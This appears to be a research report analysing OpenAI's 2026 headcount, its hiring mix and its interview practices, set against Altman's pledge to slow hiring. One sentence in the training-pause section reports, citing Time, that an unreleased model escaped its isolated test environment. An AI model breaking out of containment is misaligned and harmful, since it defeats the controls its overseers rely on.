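This depends on the figure of 4,500, which may have been out of date when the Financial Times printed it. A higher starting point makes the growth before March faster and the growth after it slower. The two rates are equal if OpenAI had about 4,900 employees on 21 March, and with more than that the plan lowers the growth rate. An error of 400 is quite possible in a rounded figure from unnamed sources. Even then, growth would slow only slightly, whereas Altman had pledged to slow it "dramatically".

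### How the plan might fit the pledge

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI dropped the pledge. Altman had spoken only of "planning to" slow down, competitors were gaining on the company, and in March it raised $122 billion. If so, net hiring should have risen well above 160 people a month from the spring. A statement from Altman that he had changed his mind would confirm this, but none seems to exist. The search for offices weakens this explanation, because it suggests that the company was already preparing for many more people around the time Altman made the pledge.

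Altman may instead have meant a lower growth rate. The arithmetic shows that reaching 8,000 employees would mean slower growth than in early 2025 but, on the best estimates, not slower than in January 2026. More loosely, he may have meant that OpenAI would hire more slowly than it would have without AI, in which case 8,000 could be a slowdown from, say, 10,000. Only an earlier internal plan with a higher number could support that reading, and without one nobody could show that the company had broken its pledge.

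The slowdown may have applied only to some teams. Engineering would be the obvious candidate, because Altman made the pledge while answering a question about interviewing engineers, but the Financial Times listed engineering among the areas that would get most of the new staff. Engineering could still have grown more slowly than sales, though no reliable counts by department are public.

The report could also have been wrong, or less definite than it sounded. The figure of 8,000 might have been a budget ceiling, or it might have included contractors or people who would join through acquisitions. Tetley mentions that OpenAI agreed to buy two startups, Promptfoo and Astral, in March alone, though such companies would probably supply only a small part of the 3,500 additional employees. A denial from OpenAI would support this reading. So would a headcount still near 4,500 late in the year, but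 that evidence would be ambiguous, since OpenAI could have had the plan in March and dropped it by the summer.

Headcount is the most useful evidence of whether OpenAI kept its pledge. At its old pace of hiring, OpenAI would have had about 5,100 employees in mid-July, and steady growth towards 8,000 would have brought it to about 5,900. If it had fewer than about 4,700, it had at least halved its net hiring since January and kept the pledge, regardless of what the Financial Times reported.

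### The counts made in 2026

| Date | Figure | Kind of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 2,138 | profile-based estimate | Bitscale |
| 21 March | about 4,500 | press report, two unnamed sources | Financial Times, in Tetley |
| 26 March | roughly 4,500 | press report | The Information |
| First quarter | 8,532 | profile-based estimate | Revelio Labs |
| 22 April | 2,659 | data firm's estimate | Unify |
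| June | 10,021 | profile-based estimate | Revelio Labs |
| July | 7,000 | data firm's estimate | TrueUp |
| 16 July | roughly 4,500 | press report | The Information |

There seems to be no public headcount from October through December 2026. The newest figures are the two from July, which differ by 2,500 employees.

The Information is normally the better source because its reporters cover OpenAI closely, but its July figure is probably an old one. The same sentence was on the same page on 26 March, five days after the Financial Times published its figure of 4,500, and the other short facts beside it are also word for word the same. The page is a chart of OpenAI's leaders, and a change to the chart would give it a new date even if nobody had checked the headcount. If the July figure were current, it would mean that OpenAI had added almost nobody in nearly four months, which would be a dramatic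 slowdown.

The Information has been slow to update this page before. In late November 2025, the page still gave the old figure of "more than 3,000." Data firms also leave outdated figures in place. In April 2026, Unify put a new date on its page and added the March funding round, but left its total and its impossible figure for New York unchanged from July 2025.

The figure of 7,000 comes from TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, which credits it to a data firm called Workforce.ai. The page is undated, but its latest entries are from July 2026. It also lists growth of 90% over the previous 12 months, which implies about 3,700 employees a year earlier. French-Owen's count for mid-2025 was "over 3,000", and a month or so of further hiring would have brought it to roughly 3,200. The estimate of 3,700 was therefore about a sixth too high, which is very good for this kind of data. If the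 2026 figure has the same error, the true number in July would be about 6,000.

TrueUp's figure of 7,000 employees is almost exactly what the plan for 8,000 would have produced by then, but the match may be a coincidence. TrueUp also lists OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, or $100 million per employee, which implies about 8,500 employees.

A reported figure for average tenure also fits the press count of 4,500 employees in March 2026 much better than Revelio Labs' count of 8,500. Business Chief puts the average tenure of OpenAI's American staff at around 16 months, without giving a source. If nobody had left, the reported headcounts, which rose from 375 in the winter of 2022–23 to 4,500 in March 2026, would produce an average of about 17 months. If OpenAI had employed 8,500 people in March, thousands of extra recent arrivals would have pulled the average down to about a year.

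### What a flawed series can show

Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* has the only quarterly figures from both before and after the pledge, but their level is clearly wrong. If the first-quarter estimate were right, OpenAI would have passed its target of 8,000 employees at about the time the Financial Times reported that target.

Revelio Labs' regional count also looks too high. It lists 682 people in Northern Europe for June 2026, a region that usually includes Britain and Ireland. OpenAI had only about 200 people in London in April, so Dublin and any other offices in the region would need nearly 500 between them for that count to be right.

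A series with the wrong level can still show the direction of change if its errors stay about the same from quarter to quarter.

| Quarter | Revelio Labs estimate | Increase | Growth over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 5,687 | 574 | 11% |
| Q3 2025 | 6,413 | 726 | 13% |
| Q4 2025 | 7,450 | 1,037 | 16% |
| Q1 2026 | 8,532 | 1,082 | 15% |
| Q2 2026 | 10,021 | 1,489 | 17% |

The table shows no sign of a slowdown. The growth rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points in the quarter of the pledge, then rose to its highest level in the table in the second quarter. The second quarter is better evidence of the pledge's effect, because part of the headcount increase in early 2026 reflects decisions OpenAI made before Altman spoke. People who accepted jobs in December may not have started until February, and many take weeks to update their profiles.

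The increase in real employees depends on how the estimate is wrong. If it is too high by a constant factor, its percentages are right. If it includes a constant number of people who don't work for OpenAI, the increases in the third column are right and the percentages are too low. A constant number fitted better up to mid-2025. A constant factor has fitted better since then, because the estimate was 1.9 times the reported headcount in both mid-2025 and March 2026.

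Dividing the June estimate by 1.9 gives about 5,300 employees, while adding the whole second-quarter increase to March's 4,500 gives about 6,000. By these estimates, net hiring in the quarter was between 260 and 500 employees a month, compared with 160 before the pledge.

Both methods could be wrong, because the number of profiles that wrongly list OpenAI may have grown as the company became more famous. But such errors would have to be very large to hide a real slowdown. If OpenAI had halved its net hiring to 80 a month, only about 240 (16%) of the 1,489 people that Revelio Labs added in the second quarter would have been new employees, compared with about half over the previous three quarters.

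Job postings rose too. Revelio Labs counts 456 new postings a month in the first half of 2026, up from 245 in 2025 and 140 in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI added about two people for every three postings, and the same ratio in 2026 would mean adding about 300 people a month. This is the weakest of the estimates, since one posting can lead to several hires or to none. Revelio's figures also have faults. It reports that open postings rose 105%, from 736 in 2025 to 1,649 in 2026, but the increase between those numbers is 124%. TrueUp found only 728 jobs open in July.

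OpenAI's own statements provide little evidence. In *Recruiting Optimization Manager*, an undated job advert that was online in June 2026, OpenAI sought someone to build hiring systems that can scale as the company "continues to grow rapidly and globally". Such language is common in job adverts, but a company that had sharply cut its hiring would have less need for the post.

On this evidence, OpenAI probably had between 5,300 and 6,000 employees in the middle of 2026. At its earlier pace of hiring, it would have had about 5,000. The estimates share some weaknesses, and most start from the same figure of 4,500, but they all suggest that hiring sped up after the pledge. The only figure that suggests otherwise is one that The Information probably carried over from March.

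It is much less certain whether OpenAI was on course for 8,000 employees. If headcount grew 17% a quarter, a June total of 5,300 would reach about 7,300 by the end of December, and a June total of 6,000 would reach about 8,300.

### The training pause and the weak autumn

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in Time on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. These changes could have affected the pace of hiring, since OpenAI might need fewer researchers if it trains fewer models, or it might need more people for safety work.

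Job adverts show no sudden stop in hiring. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from a small site that monitors company job boards, counted 749 open jobs on 21 August, three days after the news of the pause. The July figure of 728 comes from a different tracker, so the difference may not be a real rise, but a large withdrawal of adverts would have been visible. A company can also stop making offers and leave its adverts up, and FirstIn found one for a safety researcher that had been open for 3.2 years.

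Also in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the dispute is about how OpenAI organised one team and is not evidence of a company-wide cut. TrueUp's record of layoffs at OpenAI, which runs to July, lists only one person, presumably Altman, in November 2023.

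Revenue growth stalled only after the third quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Landymore adds that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

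By early December, OpenAI reportedly wanted employees to focus on raising revenue in the short term rather than adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). Like the "code red" memo a year earlier, this instruction was about what employees should work on, and it could lead to less hiring overall or more hiring in sales.

No report seems to link the pause or the flat revenue to a change in hiring, and there is no known hiring freeze or round of layoffs at OpenAI in 2026. This is only limited evidence that hiring was unaffected, because any effect of the poor autumn would appear from October onwards, and there is no headcount for those months.

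Saving money would have been a reason for OpenAI to cut the plan back, but not an overwhelming one. At the British cash cost of about $1.1 million per employee, 3,500 more people would cost nearly $4 billion a year. That is about $1 billion a quarter once they had all started, compared with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

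## Which jobs OpenAI went on filling

The Financial Times report of March 2026 mentioned engineers, researchers, salespeople and specialists in "technical ambassadorship". The specialists' job was to help businesses make better use of OpenAI's tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* linked much of the planned hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents in a company's everyday work, which often requires hands-on development at the customer's site.

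OpenAI advertises this sort of work under several titles, including AI Deployment Manager and Applied AI Architect. The best documented is forward-deployed engineer, who works with a customer to adapt the supplier's software to the customer's business. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes the role as alternating between the customer's teams and the supplier's product engineers. The data company Palantir did the most to shape the role, and until 2016 it had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers.

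### What a forward-deployed engineer does

OpenAI (2026) describes a typical project as beginning with a study of where AI could be most useful to the customer. The engineers and the customer's managers choose a few workflows to start with. The engineers then work inside the organisation to design, build and test a system, and connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advert for a post in London, makes the engineer responsible from the first prototype until the system runs reliably in daily use. The post requires at least five years' experience and up to 50% travel.

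In *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), Colin Jarvis, who runs forward-deployed engineering at OpenAI, gives the example of a customer in Japan with many old applications. Moving just one of them to newer technology can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer might spend one day asking the payments team what the new system must get right, and the next day turn the answers into tests. On other days the engineer writes the migration code or a screen that shows its progress.

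The model on this project kept making simple mistakes. The engineers try to describe such problems to OpenAI's researchers as specifically as possible. They might say, for instance, that the model has trouble translating certain kinds of COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java and needs more training examples. New engineers should expect to spend about half their time with customers, or around 80% in Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Jarvis wants the engineers to make themselves unnecessary, because if a customer needs them again for the same problem, they probably didn't solve it.

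OpenAI's favourite example is the Spanish bank BBVA, which wanted to automate the writing of credit documents, a yearly task. Arnaud Fournier, the technology chief of OpenAI's new services business, told The Decoder (*OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth*) that OpenAI's engineers instead proposed a system that would reassess credit risk every day or week. 赵's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, adds that the bank's own team had already worked on the tool for months. An OpenAI engineer introduced agents that check other agents' output, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

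It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the engineer. Fournier also credits newer models, which improved after his team reported weaknesses in reading documents. BBVA has also invested in the services business, so it has a reason to praise the work.

### Why selling agents takes people

An employee can use a chatbot on the first day, but an agent that takes over part of a company's work needs access to the right records, limits on what it may change, and some way for staff to check its results. Fournier argued that a model creates value only once a company has built it into a process that complies with the rules and that the company can monitor.

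Other software companies have the same difficulty, and big consulting firms have long made money by installing their products. In February 2026 OpenAI formed what it calls Frontier Alliances with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini. Fortune (2026) reported that the consultants are training teams in OpenAI's technology and that OpenAI's engineers work alongside them.

OpenAI could hardly do all this work itself. Jarvis said a team usually has one to five engineers per customer and works with them for a few months to several years. In August, OpenAI and its services business together had about 340 such staff, enough for roughly 70 to 340 customers at a time. More than a million businesses use OpenAI's products, and although most don't need this help, even a small fraction of them would be more than those staff could serve.

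Altman based his case for slower hiring on what engineers can build with AI. The amount of deployment work depends more on the number of customers, and much of that work is finding out what they need. AI can speed up the coding in a migration, but it probably saves less of the time spent with the customer's payments team.

### The OpenAI Deployment Company

On 11 May 2026 OpenAI launched a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. OpenAI owns most of it and controls it. The other investors are 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, led by the private equity firm TPG. DeployCo started with more than $4 billion for operations and acquisitions. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) pointed out that Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey had put money into a business that might take work from them.

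DeployCo got most of its first staff by buying companies. At the launch, OpenAI announced a deal to buy Tomoro, a British consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July, DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, a firm whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that this would give DeployCo hundreds of engineers. By mid-August, DeployCo had about 200 people, according to Ojstersek. If both deals had closed by then, only about 50 of them came from Northslope and all other recruitment combined. Some staff were on loan from OpenAI's in-house team.

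That team had grown from two people to around 140. Ojstersek dates its start to 2025, but Fournier, who co-founded it, says 2024. Jarvis said OpenAI wants to keep the in-house team fairly small so it can concentrate on bringing lessons back to product and research, while DeployCo keeps expanding.

OpenAI has not said publicly whether DeployCo's staff count as its employees. It calls DeployCo both "a new company" and a "standalone business unit", and Ojstersek describes a separate entity that is still part of OpenAI. A parent company normally includes a subsidiary it controls in its accounts, so if OpenAI listed its shares, its reported headcount would probably include DeployCo's staff. A headcount that a source inside OpenAI gave to the press might leave them out.

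Whether to count DeployCo's 200 people made little difference in August, when they equalled 3% to 4% of OpenAI's probable headcount. It could matter more later if OpenAI keeps its own team small and expands DeployCo. The parent's headcount could then grow slowly while the number of people doing its work rises quickly, and outside investors would pay part of the cost. Any test of the January pledge against a later headcount will therefore depend on which staff are counted.

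The 150 people from Tomoro equal about a month of OpenAI's net hiring before the pledge. There seem to be no published staff numbers for Northslope, or for the two startups OpenAI agreed to buy in March: Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing the security of AI systems, and Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers.

### What the job adverts show

OpenAI publishes its open jobs, and several other sites count them. The lowest count below comes from the job site refresh.cv, and the highest from *Careers at OpenAI*, a page run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

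| Date in 2026 | Open jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 577 | refresh.cv |
| 23 July | 728 | TrueUp |
| 21 August | 749 | FirstIn |
| 23 August | 750 | OpenAI |
| 2 September | 833 | a16z |
| Between 7 September and 5 November | 814 | OpenAI |

FirstIn's count nearly matches OpenAI's own from two days later, so at least one tracker was accurate. The rise from June to July may reflect only the change of source. The safest comparison is between OpenAI's own two lists, where the number of jobs rose by 64, or 9%.

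In July, TrueUp classed 287 of the 728 openings, or 39%, as software engineering. Business operations and programme management made up 12%, artificial intelligence 10%, marketing 8%, and sales engineering (technical staff who help to sell a product) 7%. These categories can mislead, because a forward-deployed engineer could reasonably go under software or sales.

OpenAI's own team names are also a poor basis for comparisons over time, because the company changes them. In August it listed its junior sales posts under "Sales", and in the autumn under a new heading, "Account Associates". Job titles change less, so the table compares several groups of titles on OpenAI's two lists.

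| Job title | 23 August | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Account Director (sales) | 33 | 40 |
| Applied AI Architect or Engineer (mostly customer work) | 34 | 56 |
| AI Support Engineer | 9 | 14 |
| Dedicated Support Engineer | 0 | 6 |
| Android and backend engineers | 8 | 8 |
| Data Scientist | 17 | 12 |
| Agent Post-Training (research) | 8 | 2 |
| All jobs | 750 | 814 |

Adverts in the first four rows rose by 40, equal to over 60% of the net increase across the list. The number of adverts for the product engineering titles in the table didn't change, and the number for data science and research titles fell. This looks like a shift towards jobs working with customers, but some of it comes from how OpenAI writes its adverts. In August OpenAI listed one "Codex Deployment Engineer" in San Francisco. The later list had no such job, but it had nine adverts for an "Applied AI Engineer" working on Codex,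 each in a different city. OpenAI may also have merged several specialised research adverts into a general one. The table leaves out posts advertised simply as "Software Engineer", a common title at OpenAI, so it can't show whether engineering as a whole grew or shrank.

The sales adverts show where OpenAI was expanding. At least 18 of the 33 account director adverts in August were for posts outside the United States, in cities such as Tokyo, Sydney, Singapore and Munich. A month earlier, 80% of all OpenAI openings were in the United States, according to TrueUp.

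OpenAI was also hiring for many jobs outside customer work. It wanted people to sell advertising, design gears for robots, write software for a consumer device and install networks in data centres, and someone to deal with local communities in Ohio. Coding agents can do little of the physical work, and several of these businesses barely existed at OpenAI when it had 1,000 employees.

### Why openings are a poor measure of hires

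One advert can cover many posts. OpenAI listed a single "Account Director, Digital Native New Business" for four locations, without saying how many people it wanted in each. Another entry, "Data Center Compute, OpenHouse Savannah 2026", looks like an invitation to a recruiting event. The lists also contain mistakes. In August, an advert for a forward-deployed engineer in Seattle gave the location as Paris.

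FirstIn found that one OpenAI advert for a data engineer had been open for 2.9 years and one for an alignment researcher for two years. OpenAI may have failed to fill these jobs, or it may have hired dozens of people through the adverts and left them up to find more.

Even a perfect list would only count the jobs open on one day. That number depends on how many people the company hires and how long each job takes to fill. A company that hires 250 people a month and takes three months to fill each job has 750 openings. If it halves its hiring and takes six months to fill each job, it still has 750. Hiring could therefore have risen or fallen a lot even though the numbers for July and August were steady.

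The lists cover only the second half of the year, and no dated copy of OpenAI's careers page from before the January pledge seems to be available, so they can't show whether the pledge changed the mix of jobs.

### Recruiters and senior hires

A month after the pledge, Arvind KC, who had held senior roles at Roblox, Google, Palantir and Meta, joined as chief people officer, exchange4media reported. In June 2026 Liz Wamai became head of recruiting after more than three years at Netflix. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had held the post in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). He had previously worked in research and safety and led OpenAI's preparedness team, whereas Wamai had spent much of her career in recruiting, including at Meta and Bloomberg. A professional recruiter could suit either a company that plans to hire thousands of people or one that wants to hire fewer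 people more carefully.

OpenAI filled several senior sales posts in 2026. In August it hired Dali Rajic, president of the security company Wiz, as chief revenue officer (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year*). He succeeded Denise Dresser, who had run Slack before joining OpenAI. Within a month Rajic had hired Brian McCarthy from SpaceX to run worldwide sales (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*). *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026) lists five more executives hired to work with the firms that resell and install OpenAI's products.

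Haranas writes for CRN, a trade publication for those firms, so such lists overstate the share of sales hires. His earlier list, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026), also includes two technical hires: Ruoming Pang, a researcher who left Meta after about seven months, and Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI also recruited Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini models, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was to run a new policy team. OpenAI was still competing for well-known researchers while it built up its sales management.

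### Teams that shrank or closed

OpenAI retreated most clearly in video, where it had put Sora on hold to control costs. Bloomberg reported on 17 April that the leader of the Sora team and the head of OpenAI's science initiatives were leaving (the story is listed on Simplify's *Senior Technical Recruiter* page). There are no public figures for how many people worked on Sora or how many of them moved to other teams.

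OpenAI denied the August report that it had disbanded its preparedness team. Both of its later job lists include a data scientist for "Preparedness". This slightly favours OpenAI's account, though the company may have left an old advert up.

### Whether hiring moved from engineering to sales

OpenAI clearly added people who sell and install its products, and in the autumn it was advertising for many more. But it probably added between 1,100 and 1,800 people in total from the pledge to the middle of the year. The 340 deployment staff would make up less than a third of that increase, even if all of them had joined in that time and counted as OpenAI employees.

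OpenAI was also still looking for engineers. In July, six months after the pledge, software engineering was by far its largest category of openings. OpenAI may still have hired fewer engineers than it otherwise would have, and sales may have grown faster than engineering. OpenAI has not published the staff counts by department, from before and after January, needed to settle either point.

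## How OpenAI interviews candidates who use AI

In the same answer in which he made the January pledge, Altman proposed that OpenAI test engineers by watching them work with AI instead of giving them the usual coding exercise. Interview guides and candidates' reports from the first half of 2026 still describe the usual exercise, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a change.

### The process OpenAI describes

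The main source on OpenAI's interview process is its *Interview guide*, an undated page that was online in July 2026. Recruiters usually take a week to read an application. The next step is a call with a recruiter or the hiring manager, followed by one or more skills tests, such as a coding session with an interviewer or a take-home project. Candidates who pass spend four to six hours with four to six interviewers over a day or two, by video unless they choose to visit the San Francisco office. OpenAI wants engineers to produce well-designed solutions, fast and high-quality code, and good tests, and to show how they solve problems.

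The guide contains no rule on using AI, but recruiters send candidates separate details before each test, which could include one. The page also looks old. It recommends Spinning Up in Deep RL, a course OpenAI published in 2018, and its remark that interviews "will continue to take place virtually" seems to date from the pandemic. OpenAI could have changed its interviews without updating the guide.

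Outside descriptions disagree about how hard the tests were. Harvard University's *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025) warned that the coding questions were "very, very hard", while University of Miami's *Get a Job at OpenAI* (2025) reported that candidates found them average. Both may be right, since difficulty may vary by interviewer. Exponent's *Get a Job at OpenAI* (2026), a guide from a company that coaches candidates, says that OpenAI has no shared question bank or formal interviewer training, and that many interviewers reuse problems from their previous employers.

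### Altman's proposal

Altman told the town hall that ordinary coding interviews had become less relevant. He proposed giving candidates a task that, a year earlier, one person could not have finished in two weeks, and watching them do it with AI in 10 or 20 minutes.

Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so the candidate would have to work at least 240 times as fast as a person could the year before. This speedup is weak evidence of how much AI raises an engineer's normal output, because OpenAI would choose tasks that agents do well.

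Tibo Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, had already said something similar in an interview recorded around the launch of the GPT-5.2 model, shortly before the town hall. According to the transcript, Learning Library's *Codeex*, he said OpenAI used to set hard programming tasks and pick the best performers. Now people who would not excel at such tasks could still be very successful at the company, which made them harder to spot. The interviewer asked about candidates who secretly read out ChatGPT's answers. Sottiaux replied that OpenAI held many interviews on site, but that employees use AI all the time, so the interview needed to change, perhaps by no longer limiting the tools candidates can use.

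Sarah Warkov, an OpenAI recruiter who reviewed more than 1,000 applicants a month for robotics jobs, said at an OpenAI event in September 2025 that she looked for people who had built something from start to finish. This impressed her much more than a list of technologies. A coding puzzle doesn't measure this kind of work, but Altman's test would let an interviewer watch a candidate do a small version of it.

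### What changed in 2026

Altman was describing a plan for engineering interviews, and later accounts describe familiar ones. Stellar Moments' summary, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, calls the proposal "the new engineering interview at OpenAI", as if the company already used it.

In an anonymous Glassdoor review, an applicant who interviewed in San Francisco in May 2026 listed four one-hour coding rounds, two of them on machine learning. Agbola's guide *OpenAI Coding Interview (questions and prep)*, updated in June, describes rounds of 45 to 60 minutes in which candidates build small working systems while the interviewer adds requirements. In some rounds, candidates fix or reorganise flawed code, which the interviewer may present as a colleague's work. Agbola collected the questions from candidate forums, so some probably predate the pledge.

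Exponent describes one test that involves AI, which is for data scientists. They first analyse an experiment at home over 48 hours. In the review that follows, they correct mistakes in database queries or Python code written by an AI. Exponent doesn't say when OpenAI introduced this test. For engineers, Exponent lists an hour of coding and an hour of system design before the final round.

None of these accounts mentions a test like Altman's. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had not widely adopted one by early summer, since coaching companies have a strong incentive to learn about new kinds of interviews. Candidates do keep some details confidential. In Glassdoor's *Software Engineer* (2025), a new graduate declined to reveal the two problems in OpenAI's online test, but still described the format and mentioned that an AI had failed to solve them afterwards. OpenAI could have tried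 Altman's test in a few teams, or started using it later in the year, without it appearing in any of these accounts.

The only change OpenAI has confirmed is a pilot "mission interview", which is unrelated to coding. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*, reported on 5 October that applicants for marketing and human resources jobs would discuss how they could contribute to the company's mission. OpenAI wants to see how they weigh trade-offs, and told Forlini that disagreement is welcome. The interviewer comes from a different team, and OpenAI is creating a training course for these interviewers. If Exponent is right that interviewers previously had no formal training, the course is a step towards a more uniform process.

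Forlini also puts OpenAI's staff at roughly 8,000, a public headcount for the autumn that is newer than the conflicting figures from July. If she is right, OpenAI reached its target of 8,000 almost three months early, adding about 540 people a month since March. But she gives no source, and her number may simply repeat the target reported in March. Her figure of 830 open jobs was up to date, which makes the headcount slightly more credible.

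### A sample task

Agbola's list includes building a simplified spreadsheet. For Altman's test, an interviewer might give a candidate 20 minutes to build a spreadsheet that several people can edit at once in their browsers, with formulas, an undo button and import from Excel. This second task is an illustration and doesn't come from OpenAI.

A good candidate would first settle what the request leaves open, such as whose change wins when two people edit the same cell at once, and whether "undo" reverses the user's own last change or the last change by anyone. The candidate could then decide how the agents' code should store a cell, and assign the formulas to one agent, the syncing between browsers to another and the Excel import to a third. A fourth agent could write tests from the candidate's rules without looking at the others' code. The interviewer can watch the candidate split up the work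 and ask why they divided it that way.

Suppose the agents report that everything works. Cell A1 contains 10, B1 doubles A1, and C1 adds A1 and B1, so the cells show 10, 20 and 30. The candidate changes A1 to 20. B1 correctly becomes 40, but C1 shows 40 instead of 60 because the program recalculated C1 before B1 and used B1's old value of 20.

A candidate who checks only B1 will miss this. Another might notice it and tell an agent to fix C1, which could repair that cell but leave the same fault everywhere else. A stronger candidate would see that the program must recalculate each cell after the cells it depends on, and would ask the agent to implement that.

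Even so, the score could leave out a lot. Nobody can read thousands of lines of new code in 20 minutes, so the interviewer learns little about how easy the program would be to change six months later. If the agents need five minutes per round, the candidate makes only three or four rounds of decisions. And if an agent gets the order of calculation right the first time, the candidate can't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

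### Luck, familiarity and weak fundamentals

Two equally good candidates can give an agent the same instructions and get programs of different quality. Interviewers can reduce the effect of luck by scoring the candidate's decisions more than the finished program. They can also give everyone the same faulty AI-written code to check, as OpenAI reportedly does with data science candidates. Using several tasks also helps, since the average score on four independent tasks has half the random spread of a single score. Four 20-minute tasks would take 80 minutes.

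Candidates may also do badly because they don't know the tool. Swizec, in *Software engineer interviews for the age of AI*, found that an hour with AI revealed a lot about how candidates explore unfamiliar code and ask about the business, but small differences between Claude, Cursor and Copilot seemed to confuse some of them. CoderPad, which sells interview software, lets its applicants choose their AI model and practise beforehand. The same rule would be sensible for OpenAI, because a candidate who normally uses a rival's agent might feel obliged to use Codex.

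It is fair to test some familiarity with AI tools. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, argues that a company that expects engineers to work with AI should assess how well they do it. But a good engineer can probably learn a new tool in weeks, and the tools change constantly, so fluency with one of them deserves little weight. By September 2026, Sottiaux was stressing skills that don't depend on a particular product. According to 龙, in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, he said that people who do well at OpenAI quickly work out how an unfamiliar system works. He also thought engineers needed to state their goals clearly and have good taste in software design.

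The most serious worry is that AI can hide a lack of basic knowledge. Jenney (2026), in *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, recalls interviewing candidates for a startup that allowed unlimited use of AI. One candidate produced a correct solution but couldn't explain its first line, and around 20% of candidates had similar trouble. A test that scored only working code would have passed them. Jenney caught them with a simple question, so interviewers can largely solve the problem by asking candidates to explain their work. Sonar lets engineers use AI in coding interviews but also sets one very simple problem without it, according to its *Our Philosophy*. OpenAI could do the same by adding Altman's test to its existing coding rounds instead of replacing them.

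Demir cites a 2026 CoderPad survey in which 34% of hiring leaders banned AI from interviews and assessments, though he cautions that a vendor's survey does not measure the industry precisely.

### Tests that AI learned to pass

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has published the most detailed account of what happens to a hiring test when candidates may use AI. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test for performance engineers, who make code run faster on AI chips. More than 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024. They had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and could use AI as they would at work.

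By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The new Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume used that model to find where it began to struggle, started a second version from that point, and cut the time to two hours. The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached its passing mark in under an hour and matched the best human score after two hours. The candidate who set that score had used an earlier Claude model heavily.

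Colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume refused, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still had plenty to contribute on the job. Others proposed requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. Hume feared that candidates would spend half their time understanding the problem while Claude got far ahead, and that their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

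Hume's first idea for a replacement was a difficult problem from his own work, but Claude solved that too. The third version consists of puzzles that use a tiny, unusual instruction set, and Opus 4.5 did poorly on them. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well, but Hume regretted that the test no longer resembled the job.

Altman's test would be even more vulnerable to this problem because candidates would have only 10 or 20 minutes, compared with Hume's two hours, to understand the task and improve on the agent's work. OpenAI would have to try each task on an agent alone before giving it to candidates. If the agent succeeded without help, OpenAI would learn almost nothing from a candidate's success. OpenAI would also need to replace its tasks often, since each new model could make them too easy.

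Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* still tells candidates not to use AI in live interviews or take-home tests unless the company says otherwise. But in October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager there, dropped the coding interview for his own team because he no longer learned anything useful from it. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that he had not settled on a replacement and was looking through portfolios for small prototypes that showed taste and careful thought. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents, which is close to what Altman had proposed.

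The trading firm Jane Street is adding AI to its interviews more cautiously. In the summer of 2026 it began testing new interviews for students and recent graduates, according to its *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*. Candidates write less code themselves and spend more time designing software, checking code quality and using AI to write code. They don't need a polished way of working with agents, and most rounds are still ordinary coding interviews without AI.

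## Coding with AI inside OpenAI and the size of its engineering teams

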